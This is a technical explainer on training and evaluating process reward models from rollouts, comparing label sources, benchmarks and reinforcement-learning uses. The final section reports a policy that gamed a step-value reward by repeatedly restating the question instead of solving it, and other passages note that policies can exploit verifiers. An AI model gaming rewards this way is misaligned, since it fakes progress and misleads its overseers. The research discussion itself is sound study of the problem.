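*Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2023) applied the idea to mathematical solutions and defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A completer, in this case a different model from the one that wrote the solutions, continued from each step eight times.

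Du and colleagues describe this "potential" as mathematically equivalent to advantage, but their formula for the labels doesn't subtract the value of the prefix before the step. Each label is therefore the value of the prefix that ends with the step. An empty remark in the middle of a promising solution gets a high label, and a sensible line after a fatal mistake gets a low one. Subtracting the starting value wouldn't change the ranking of possible next steps from the same prefix, since they all share that value. But it would make a large difference when comparing steps at different points in one trace, because only the subtraction separates a step's contribution from everything before it.

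Researchers need the rollouts only to make training data. Once a PRM is trained to predict the values, it can score a new solution without rollouts or an answer key.

Li and Li connect the subtraction to a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues about rewards for intermediate progress. The proof shows that a designer can assign any score to each state and add a bonus at every step equal to the change in score, without changing which policy is best. If the score is the value, the bonus is the advantage. The bonuses along a trace add up to its outcome minus a constant that depends only on the question, so a policy cannot increase the total by adding steps that make no progress.

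### How Snell and colleagues trained their PRM

Snell and colleagues used this method after their PRM trained on public human labels proved too easy to exploit. They prompted their base model, PaLM 2-S*, with four worked examples and sampled 16 solutions to each training question. They then ran 16 rollouts from every step of each solution, using the same model and prompt. They discarded solutions without a usable final answer because these had made the PRM worse in early tests.

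If the same model writes the solutions and completes the rollouts, the labels describe the model the PRM will later guide. With a separate completer, a prefix may get a high value because the completer can finish the solution, even if the original model could not.

The training target at each step was the soft label, meaning the share of the 16 rollouts that succeeded. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the base model to predict this number with a binary cross-entropy loss,

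loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)],

where y is the soft label and ŷ is the prediction. For a single label, the loss is smallest when ŷ equals y. If two steps that look the same to the PRM have labels of 0.25 and 0.50, the best prediction for both is the average, 0.375. The PRM therefore learns to estimate the base model's chance of success from each point, which is not quite the same as whether the step is valid.

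Snell and colleagues compared three ways to score a whole solution: taking the lowest step score, multiplying all the step scores, or using only the last one. The last score worked best, although earlier researchers had preferred the lowest. Snell and colleagues think the soft labels explain the difference. The worked example suggests why, since a perfect PRM would score its four steps 0.50, 0.40, 0.95 and 1.00. The lowest score is 0.40 and the product is 0.19, even though the solution is certainly correct. The low early scores reflect a difficulty that the model later overcame, and only the last score is based on the whole solution.

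A PRM used this way does the same job as an ORM, but it still beat an ORM trained from the same base model, and the gap grew with the number of samples to choose from. Snell and colleagues suggest that step-by-step training may help mainly through representation learning. Predicting success at every step may teach the network features of good and bad reasoning that also help it judge the final answer.

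That is plausible, but the PRM's labels also took far more computation to produce. Each rollout is a complete solution with a known grade, so it could have served as another training example for an ORM. Snell and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two verifiers trained on the same amount of sampled text, so it is hard to tell how much of the PRM's advantage comes from judging steps and how much from more data.

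### Hard and soft labels

Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels, which are 1 if any rollout reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rationale is that a correct answer should be reachable from a correct prefix, so one success is enough to show that nothing has gone wrong yet. But a model can also reach the correct answer after a wrong step, by noticing the error or making a second one that cancels it.

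For a prefix with value p, the chance of a positive hard label from n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the pass@k formula applied in the middle of a trace. If the model reaches the correct answer from a wrong step 10% of the time, the hard label for that step is positive 57% of the time with eight rollouts, 81% with 16, and almost always with 50. More rollouts therefore make this wrong step more likely to be labeled correct. The opposite error affects correct steps on hard questions. If the model succeeds from a sound prefix only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 66% of cases, and the prefix is labeled wrong.

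A soft label averages 0.10 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. More rollouts make the label more precise, but the two averages stay close together even though only one prefix contains a mistake. A soft label can therefore estimate the chance of success well without reliably showing whether the prefix is correct.

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared soft and hard labels, using eight rollouts for each estimate. A PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly on a small test set, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. A third PRM, trained to predict which of two steps from the same prefix was better, reached 64.2%.

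Soft labels depend more visibly on the completer's ability. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this near the first apparent error by dividing the value of each prefix by the completer's success rate on the bare question, with a maximum of 1. Suppose 30% of rollouts succeed after some step. If the completer solves the bare question 60% of the time, the corrected label is 0.5, because the chance of success has halved. If it solves the question only 30% of the time, the label is 1, because the chance of success hasn't changed. The advantage compares the same two kinds of number by subtraction instead of division.

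### Sampling error

A value estimated from n rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true value. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates. If both values are near p and the rollouts are independent, the advantage has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. The table gives this error and the change in value between two prefixes that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

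| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of an advantage | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.18 | about 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.10 | about 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.07 | about 0.20 |
| 392 | 0.04 | about 0.10 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. With 16 rollouts, the test can reliably detect the effect of a single step only if that step raises the chance of success from one half to near certainty. Estimates are more precise when the chance of success is near 0 or 1. Du and colleagues calculate that 50 rollouts can detect a change of about 0.17 when the value is around 0.1.

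In the worked example, with 20 rollouts per prefix, the standard error is about 0.16. The gain of 0.55 at step 3 is more than three times that, so it is very probably real. The loss of 0.10 at step 2 could easily be chance, so there may be no real effect for the tempting totals to explain.

This much noise matters less for training a PRM than for studying one trace. A PRM learns from very many steps, so the random errors in soft labels tend to average out, but someone who wants to know whether line 47 rescued a particular solution has only the rollouts around that line.

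Long traces add to the problem. If 300 steps have no effect, testing each at the 5% level will still flag about 15 of them. With 50 rollouts per prefix and a true value of 0.5 throughout, the largest of the 300 apparent gains will be around 0.3. Each estimated value is also used to calculate two advantages, so an error in it affects both. If the estimate after step 10 is too low, step 10 looks worse than it is and step 11 looks better by the same amount.

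Du and colleagues reduce the noise by assuming that the value stays constant for a stretch of the trace and then jumps. An algorithm looks for the jumps and pools all the rollouts within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps with 50 rollouts per step therefore has 1,250 rollouts for estimating its value. In simulations, the algorithm found a jump of 0.1 in 96% of cases with 25 steps on each side and in 54% with 10. They then kept a jump only if it was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and if they could place it at a single step. Of the 17,310 jumps the algorithm found, 7,563 met both conditions.

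Pooling gives misleading results when the value changes gradually. In another simulation, Du and colleagues spread a rise evenly over five steps, and in 81% of cases their method attributed the change to a single step. They estimate that such sustained rises or falls affect 2% to 6% of traces when they measure correctness, and 4% to 13% when they measure agreement with the original answer. The method also misses any change that the next step immediately reverses, though they found few of those.

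Combining the rollouts from one step with those from later steps can also reduce noise. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) uses the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes that may follow it. If the policy sampled the next step, the rollouts after that step also give an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of the value before it. A weighted average of the two estimates can be more accurate than either. The best weights depend on how much later values vary, which is not known exactly, so the method approximates the weights.

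Mixing later rollouts into the earlier estimate works for training labels, which only need to be right on average, but it would be a poor way to measure the effect of a single step. If a step raised the true value from 0.5 to 0.9, the later rollouts would pull the earlier estimate up towards 0.9 and hide part of the increase.

### The cost of rollouts and how to reduce it

A rollout from the start of a trace is about as long as the trace, and one from near the end is very short, so the average is about half the length. For a trace with T steps and L tokens, n rollouts per step take roughly

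T × n × L/2 tokens.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) used 100 rollouts per sentence to study which sentences matter. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, if the average rollout is half as long as the trace, this takes 144 × 100 × 2,100, or about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,200 times the length of the trace. The total grows with the square of the length, because a trace twice as long has twice as many steps and its rollouts are twice as long. A trace of 1,000 steps and 30,000 tokens would need about 1.5 billion tokens.

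The compute needed for rollouts therefore limits which traces researchers study. Du and colleagues ran most of their analysis on models with thinking mode off. With it on, they used only their smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) and excluded traces of more than 600 steps, which removed 19% of the traces. Long traces come disproportionately from hard questions and failed attempts, so the remaining sample probably underrepresents both.

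Training data for a PRM needs fewer rollouts per step but many more traces. With 16 solutions to each of 12,000 training questions, Snell and colleagues had 192,000 solutions. If these averaged ten steps, 16 rollouts per step would total about 31 million. They later chose an ORM to verify revised answers because labelling every step again would have taken too much compute.

Luo and colleagues designed OmegaPRM, an algorithm that searches only for the first error in a wrong solution. Earlier work with human graders had found that labels up to the first error are enough to train a PRM. OmegaPRM finds the error by binary search. It runs eight rollouts from the midpoint of the solution. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and repeats the procedure on the second half. If they all fail, it repeats the procedure on the first half.

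In an eight-step example from Luo and colleagues, a quarter of the rollouts from step 4 succeed, so the error must come later. Half of the rollouts from step 6 succeed, so the error must be in step 7 or 8. None from step 7 succeed, so step 7 is the first error. This binary search needs rollouts at three points instead of eight, and the number of points grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Luo and colleagues divided solutions into about 16 pieces, for which binary search needs about four points and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 rollouts for checking every piece.

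OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. When some rollouts from a prefix succeed and others fail, each failure is a new wrong solution that shares its opening with the first, so the algorithm can search it without repeating the work on that opening. It prioritizes failures from prefixes with high values, where the model made a mistake it usually avoids. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels this way and 200,000 by checking every step, a 75-fold improvement. Binary search alone cuts the rollouts needed to find an error in a 16-piece solution by a factor of about four, so most of the improvement must come from something else, presumably from reusing rollouts.

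Ding and colleagues save compute by choosing which solutions to label. Running eight rollouts for each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. They accept correct solutions to questions the model usually gets right without checking each step, because these solutions rarely contain an error, and run rollouts only on wrong solutions. With a small 1.5-billion-parameter model as the completer, they report using 6% of the compute that standard labelling requires.

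Binary search depends on the same rule as hard labels, that one success proves a prefix sound, so it can fail in the same way. If the model recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, eight rollouts from just after the mistake have a 57% chance of including a success, which makes the search look for the error too late in the trace. If the question is so hard that all eight rollouts fail from a sound prefix, the search places the error too early. To limit both errors, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were very easy or very hard for the model. The search also skips most steps, so researchers still have to run rollouts from every prefix to measure each step's advantage.

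## Do rollout values show whether a step is correct?

Rollout values are only a rough guide to whether a step is correct. They estimate how often a particular model will succeed from that step, so they depend on the model, whereas the step's correctness does not. The two mostly agree on easy problems but often disagree on hard ones. Verifiers trained on rollout labels therefore tend to be poor at finding mistakes, even when they pick final answers about as well as verifiers trained on human labels.

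*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) was early to distinguish "reward", whether the steps so far are correct, from "value", whether the solution will succeed. Most researchers want a process reward model (PRM) to predict reward in this sense, but rollout labels train it to predict value.

### How value and correctness come apart

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of error. In one, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. In fact 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Suppose a strong completer continues from the false claim 16 times, and in 12 of those continuations it rechecks 481 and answers 40. The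 false step then has a value of 12/16 = 0.75.

The other problem is to subtract 212 from 2121 in base 3. The solution correctly converts 212 to 23 in base 10. A weak completer might still make a mistake in the subtraction, or in converting back to base 3, and reach the right answer in only 4 of 16 rollouts. The correct step would then have a value of 0.25, a third of the value of the false step.

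Those counts are made up, but a PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on rollout labels made both mistakes. It scored the false claim 88.9 out of 100 and the correct conversion 40.3. It also scored the last line of the first solution 58.9, although that line states a wrong answer and so has a true value of zero. Some of its errors therefore came from predicting the value wrongly, in addition to the mismatch between value and correctness.

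A step's rollout value would match its correctness exactly only if the completer always succeeded from a correct prefix and never recovered from a wrong one. A better completer succeeds more often from correct prefixes, but it usually also recovers more often from wrong ones. Hard labels therefore tend to mark wrong steps as correct when the completer is strong, and correct steps on difficult questions as wrong when it is weak.

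Xie and colleagues checked hard rollout labels against PRM800K, a public collection of solutions in which humans graded each step. The labels matched the human grades on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven Qwen models wrote the rollouts. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched slightly less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses a separate problem, sampling noise, by training on the number of successes out of N rollouts instead of treating the success rate as exact. Even without sampling noise, a rollout value can be high after a false step.

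### What better labels change

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of the labels matters. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models and had been disappointed by their own rollout-trained PRMs. They produced rollout labels by running eight completions from each step of 860,000 solutions, and judge labels by having a 72-billion-parameter language model read the same solutions and mark each step. They took human labels from PRM800K and also trained a PRM on the public Math-Shepherd data.

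They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step or recorded that there was none. The solutions come from four benchmarks, which run from grade-school problems (GSM8K) through MATH to two olympiad-level sets (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds exactly the first error, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is

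F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A verifier that approves everything gets a low F1 score, because F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy on flawed ones. On Omni-MATH, the process reward model (PRM) trained on Math-Shepherd data passed 95% of sound solutions but found the error in only 4% of flawed ones, so its F1 was 7.7.

The last column of the table gives accuracy on a different test, best-of-8, averaged over seven benchmarks.

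| Step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human graders | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

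Human labels gave the best average F1 with the least data, but they come from PRM800K, which contains different solutions. The rollout and judge labels cover the same solutions, so they make the fairest comparison, and the judge labels led by 6.4 points.

The results by difficulty fit the explanation above. On GSM8K, which Qwen's mathematics models nearly always solve, rollout labels did best of all. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions found the error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and reported an error in 45.6% of sound ones, compared with 13.7% for the human-labelled PRM. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites research suggesting that correctness and value could be orthogonal, meaning that neither provides information about the other. The GSM8K result suggests that this claim is too strong for easy problems.

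### Why best-of-8 hides bad step labels

On best-of-8 the order reversed, with rollout labels first and human labels last. This test checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as correct. When Zhang and colleagues manually checked a sample of solutions with correct answers, they found flawed steps in a substantial share, especially on harder problems. If the only correct answer among eight comes from a flawed solution, a PRM that detects the flaw gives that solution a lower score and may select a wrong answer, so it can do worse on best-of-8 than a PRM that misses the flaw.

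ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach a correct answer but contain a wrong step. Averaged over the four sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of them, while the human-labelled PRM found it in 38.2%.

In this reversal, rollout labels led human labels by only one point, and about two-thirds of that lead came from Minerva Math, one of the seven benchmarks. Majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all of these PRMs. Zhang and colleagues graded each solution by multiplying its step scores, which may have put the rollout labels at a disadvantage. Grading by the last step's score worked better for their own rollout-trained PRMs but did not help three older public ones. The results only weakly suggest that rollout labels are better for choosing answers, but they are good evidence that best-of-8 is a poor test of step labels.

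A later comparison shows the second point more clearly. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested ten PRMs on best-of-8, and all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The original Math-Shepherd PRM scored 60.4% and a PRM that Zhang and colleagues later released scored 60.6%, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 73.5 respectively.

Developers who choose a PRM by its best-of-N results may end up with something close to an ORM. Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so the answer often determined how these PRMs ranked a solution.

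### Repairing the labels

Zhang and colleagues address this with consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on those solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels, but best-of-8 scores barely changed.

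This experiment shows that filtering saves training data, but not whether rollouts add anything the judge lacks. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released are better evidence that rollouts do. The team filtered a larger set of 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge scored only 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly. The PRM also reached 67.6% on best-of-8, finally beating the majority vote. After filtering, hard labels worked better than soft ones, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues had found on unfiltered data.

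Ding and colleagues designed SCAN to clean rollout labels without a stronger judge. They compared where rollouts and human annotators placed the first error. Rollouts placed it too early mainly on questions the completer seldom solved. With a strong Qwen completer, rollouts placed the error too late mainly on questions the model usually solved, presumably because it could repair the mistake. SCAN therefore gives the apparent first error and the two steps before it soft labels, adjusted for the completer's success rate on the bare question. Other steps keep hard labels.

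A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 197,000 SCAN samples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 from training on human labels. Ding and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 19.9, but that is the underlying language model's score as a judge, before any PRM training. The advantage over human labels comes from the easier sets. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN-trained PRM still flagged errors in more than half of the solutions that had none.

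SCAN's benefits also vary with the training data. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied SCAN to the Math-Shepherd data and got 29.1, barely better than the 27.8 from the plain labels. SCAN normally samples 64 or 128 answers per question to estimate the completer's success rate and choose what to label. Using it to clean up an existing dataset may lose much of the benefit of that step.

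Xie and colleagues address the problem in the 481 example, where the completer corrects a mistake and makes the step that contained it look good. They use a language model to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being graded. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This raised average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. The check doesn't help when a step is correct but a weak completer fails to reach the right answer from it, so Xie and colleagues added a second stage. They trained a PRM, replaced the labels that differed strongly from its scores with those scores, and trained again. After three rounds, F1 reached 57.4.

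Even the best corrected labels agreed with human graders on only about 71% of steps, so the first stage leaves many errors for the second to fix. The second stage could also reinforce a PRM's mistakes, although the PRM's scores rose in every round. The finished PRM scored 75.9% on best-of-8, almost the same as majority voting at 75.8%.

### Verifiers trained without rollouts

A model trained without rollouts can still learn to forecast outcomes rather than judge whether a step is correct. Suppose a developer labels every prefix with the outcome of its trace and trains a model to predict that label. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) proves that the best possible predictor gives the rollout value, which is the average outcome of the traces that could follow from the prefix.

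Jia and colleagues instead assume that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. Their verifier gives each prefix t a probability p_t of containing an error and combines these into a probability that the whole solution is wrong:

p = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight. With α = 1, error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.52, compared with a plain average of 0.37. Taking the highest probability failed because the verifier learned to score only the finished solution.

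This verifier scored 40.2 on ProcessBench when trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions without their step labels. SCAN scored much lower on the same data, and Li and Li's method, which learns to rank steps from rollout data, scored slightly lower at 38.1. But Li and Li's method did better on the two hardest sets, and Jia and colleagues had used the MATH part of ProcessBench to choose α. They also acknowledge that their assumption fails for solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong step.

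Having the verifier reason in words has worked much better. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out its checks, label every step and then predict whether the final answer is correct. They rewarded it only for that prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus 79.3 without special training, though o1-mini, a model from 2024, scored 87.9. A non-reasoning model of the same size scored 77.7 with this method and 61.7 with SCAN.

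Fan and colleagues explain why rewarding only the final verdict can teach a model to check steps. Let Z be the written checks, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model can tell before it starts writing. They prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information that the checks contain about which steps are correct. It must be large if the outcome is hard to guess at first, the model's final error rate P_e is low, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. (H measures uncertainty, and H_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e.) The last condition often fails for software agents, which can go wrong by leaving something out. The method's average gains for these agents were only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

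The written checks seem essential. A version that gave labels without them gained 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the full version of the same model. They also make verification longer, at about 1,800 tokens per solution in that comparison. The method can also fail. One older model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its ability to find errors peaked and then declined, probably because it had learned a shortcut.

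Gadetsky and colleagues went further and trained a PRM without rollouts, step labels or correct answers. They placed a plus or minus sign after each step and scored each possible location of the first error using the probabilities a language model gave to those signs. Scoring several solutions together let the model use earlier ones as examples. They then trained the PRM to choose high-scoring locations. It averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, 11 points more than the same language model judging solutions one at a time, but well below the best supervised PRMs.

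### When a forecast is what the user needs

The strongest reply to the objection is that some users want a forecast of success. A search has to choose which partial solution to continue, and knowing whether each step is correct isn't enough for that. Restating the question is a correct step that makes no progress, and a valid substitution can lead to algebra the model can't finish. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about rewards that score each step separately, which can't reflect how a step contributes to later success. Zhang and colleagues agree that value models are particularly well suited to search.

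For search, it can help that rollout values depend on the completer, provided the completer is the model being guided. If that model nearly always corrects the false claim that 481 is prime, there is little reason to abandon a solution that contains it. Xie and colleagues' correction would lower the step's score and might cause the search to discard a promising solution, so the labels that work best for finding errors may be the wrong ones for search.

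Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly, since theirs matched supervised PRMs on best-of-8. That is reasonable when only the final answer matters, but the ten PRMs they compared scored so similarly that the test could hardly have shown a difference.

Treating rollout values as forecasts also suits traces in which the model corrects itself. ProcessBench labels only the first error, but a reasoning model may make a mistake, notice it and carry on correctly. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) adds two rules for labelling such traces. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, and a step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. Rollout values don't require these rules, because they can fall at the mistake and rise at the correction.

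Rollout values don't show whether the reasoning is sound. A student looking for the faulty line, an engineer who will reuse an intermediate result, and a developer who wants to reward valid reasoning as well as correct answers all need a judgment of the step itself. Subtracting the value before the step from the value after it doesn't provide that judgment either. If a model solves the 10101 problem 75% of the time both before and after it calls 481 prime, that false claim has an advantage of zero because it didn't change the model's chance of success.

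## Do rollout values improve search and training?

Rollout values can improve both search and training. They are most worthwhile when a developer uses them to train a verifier once and then applies it to many questions. In reinforcement learning, they have helped with short solutions, but for the long traces of current reasoning models, methods that reward only the final answer have been hard to improve on.

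### Credit assignment

A reward for a correct final answer doesn't show which steps helped produce that answer. Dividing the credit among the steps is called credit assignment.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train R1, does not divide credit among the steps of an answer. GRPO samples several answers to a question and gives every token in an answer the same score, which is that answer's reward minus the group's average, usually rescaled. If two of eight answers are correct, every token in those two gets +0.75 before rescaling, and every token in the other six gets −0.25. Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. It therefore reinforces any pointless detours in a correct answer, and it penalizes all ten steps of a wrong answer even if nine of them were sound.

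Over enough samples, these errors tend to cancel because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. But each update is noisy, and long traces make it harder to tell which choices mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, reports that R1 generates about 23,000 tokens on average for an AIME 2025 problem. GRPO assigns the same score to every token in a response.

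Rollouts can assign separate credit to each step of an answer. In the earlier example about multiples of 3 or 5, the correct trace scored 0.50 above the model's average. A whole-answer reward credits that 0.50 to all four steps, while rollouts give +0.55 to the step that avoids double counting and between −0.10 and +0.05 to each of the others.

### Replacing a value network with rollouts

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO, trains a second network to predict the value of each prefix. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) replaced the network's predictions with rollouts and left the rest of PPO unchanged. The current model generates nine rollouts from the start of each step, and all the tokens in a step share that step's advantage. The model does not train on the rollouts.

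Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the network's predictions with values from 256 rollouts. The share of predictions within 0.05 of those values rose to only 65% during training, compared with 70% to 90% for estimates from nine rollouts. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in value, which would normally suggest a well-trained network. It could probably do that largely by recognising hard questions, which doesn't help in comparing two steps on the same question.

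Nine rollouts also give an imprecise estimate when success is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.17 when the true success probability is 0.5. The estimates could be so close to the true values so often only if most prefixes were already nearly certain to succeed or fail.

VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on both GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each training step took longer, but the model needed fewer of them to match PPO's best result on MATH:

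| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 80 | 380 | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 7 billion | 312 | 583 | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

The average step times are consistent with the 1.5-fold saving for the larger model but imply a saving of only about 1.9-fold for the smaller one. Raising the number of rollouts from one to three and then to nine improved accuracy and shortened total training time, because better estimates more than made up for slower steps.

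This is good evidence that rollouts beat a value network on short solutions, but weaker evidence that they beat GRPO, which has no value network to replace. Every method trained on the same number of answers, so GRPO used much less compute and could have used the difference to train on more answers. The experiments also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and rollouts need proportionally more text as answers get longer. With nine rollouts per step, a ten-step answer needs about 45 times its length in extra text, and a 1,000-step trace needs about 4,500 times. SPO, as described in Zhang's survey, reduces this by running rollouts only at the boundaries between larger segments.

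### Guiding search by progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that a verifier should measure how much a step improves the chance of success. Snell and colleagues' PRM instead predicts the chance of success after the step.

Suppose a beam search holds two partial solutions, with values of 0.60 and 0.30, and can keep two continuations. The best continuations of the first have values of 0.70 and 0.55, and the best continuation of the second has a value of 0.50. Ranking by value keeps both continuations of the first solution, even though one of them lowered its value from 0.60 to 0.55, and drops the continuation that raised the second solution's value from 0.30 to 0.50.

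Taken alone, a continuation with a 55% chance of success is still a better bet than one with a 50% chance. The case for keeping the other is that it preserves a different line of reasoning, which may succeed if the first fails. Setlur and colleagues therefore combine the two measures and score each step by

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a).

Here Q^π is the value after the step under the search model π, A^μ is the step's advantage under the model μ that generates the rollouts, and α is the weight on progress. If π and μ are the same model, any α above 0.2 reverses the choice in the example.

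### Why use another model's rollouts?

In reinforcement learning, adding a policy's own advantages to the outcome reward changes nothing except the size of the update. The average update multiplies the score above by the direction that makes step a more likely. Subtracting the value before the step, V^π(s), leaves that average unchanged because V^π(s) is the same for every possible next step. Q^π can therefore be replaced by A^π. If μ is the policy itself, the score becomes

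A^π + αA^π = (1 + α)A^π,

which points in the same direction as the outcome reward alone.

VinePPO uses rollouts to estimate the policy's own advantages, which reduces the noise in each update. The algebra doesn't capture this benefit because it describes the average update with exact values, while real training works from a limited number of samples.

To add new information, Setlur and colleagues estimate advantages with a different policy, called a prover. A very strong or very weak prover is a poor choice because it can't separate good steps from bad ones. In one of their examples, a model solving two simultaneous equations derives a false third equation. A very strong prover recovers from the error and finds the answer, so the false step and a correct one both get an advantage of zero. A very weak prover fails after either step, so both again get zero. A useful prover succeeds after the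 correct step and fails after the false one.

They prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy, assuming exact values and a simplified form of policy:

improvement ≥ c × (Var[A^μ] + E[A^μA^π]),

where c is a positive constant that includes the learning rate, and the variance and average are taken over the steps the policy might write. The variance is large when the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The other term is positive when the prover and the policy tend to agree on which steps are good.

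Suppose two steps are equally likely, and their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05 under the policy but +0.20 and −0.20 under the prover. The bracket is then 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the policy is its own prover, the bracket is only 0.005. A prover can be weaker than the policy and still help, provided its chance of success depends more on which step the policy takes.

A simple way to get such a prover is best-of-K sampling from the model itself. If the selection is perfect, the chance of success follows the pass@k formula. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 2% after another, best-of-4 widens the gap from 8 to 27 percentage points. But if the model succeeds 50% and 30% of the time, best-of-32 almost always succeeds after either step, so the gap nearly disappears. In a search test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, best-of-4 was the best prover, ahead of best-of-2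 and best-of-32.

Beam search with verifiers trained to predict the prover's advantages was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on MATH than best-of-N with an ORM, for Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Setlur and colleagues report compute savings of 1.5-fold to 5-fold in their abstract, but 5-fold to 10-fold in the section on search. The lower range is safer to quote, and neither range appears to include the rollouts used to train the verifiers. Beam search with these verifiers also needed about an eighth as much compute as beam search guided by values alone.

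In reinforcement learning, the same kind of verifier raised accuracy by more than 7 points over training with an ORM, for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. This gain is much larger than the 1 to 2 points from earlier attempts to use automatically labelled PRMs in reinforcement learning. The smaller model matched the accuracy of its ORM-trained counterpart in a sixth of the training iterations. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the larger model. These comparisons don't count the compute used for the rollouts behind the verifier.

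### Why DeepSeek avoided step rewards

DeepSeek reached a different conclusion while developing R1. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) cites DeepSeek's report for several objections to PRMs. Fine-grained steps are hard to define and to check for correctness, and a separate reward model takes extra compute and the policy can exploit it. Rollouts can use line breaks to separate steps and don't require checking each one, but the extra compute and the risk of exploitation remain.

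When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with its value under a strong prover, the trained policy exploited the reward by only rephrasing the question and never solving it. If the prover succeeds 95% of the time from any point, ten restatements earn 9.5. Rewarding advantages, which measure how much each step changes the prover's chance of success, would give them about zero. However, a trained verifier only predicts advantages, so a policy can still learn to write steps that the verifier scores too highly.

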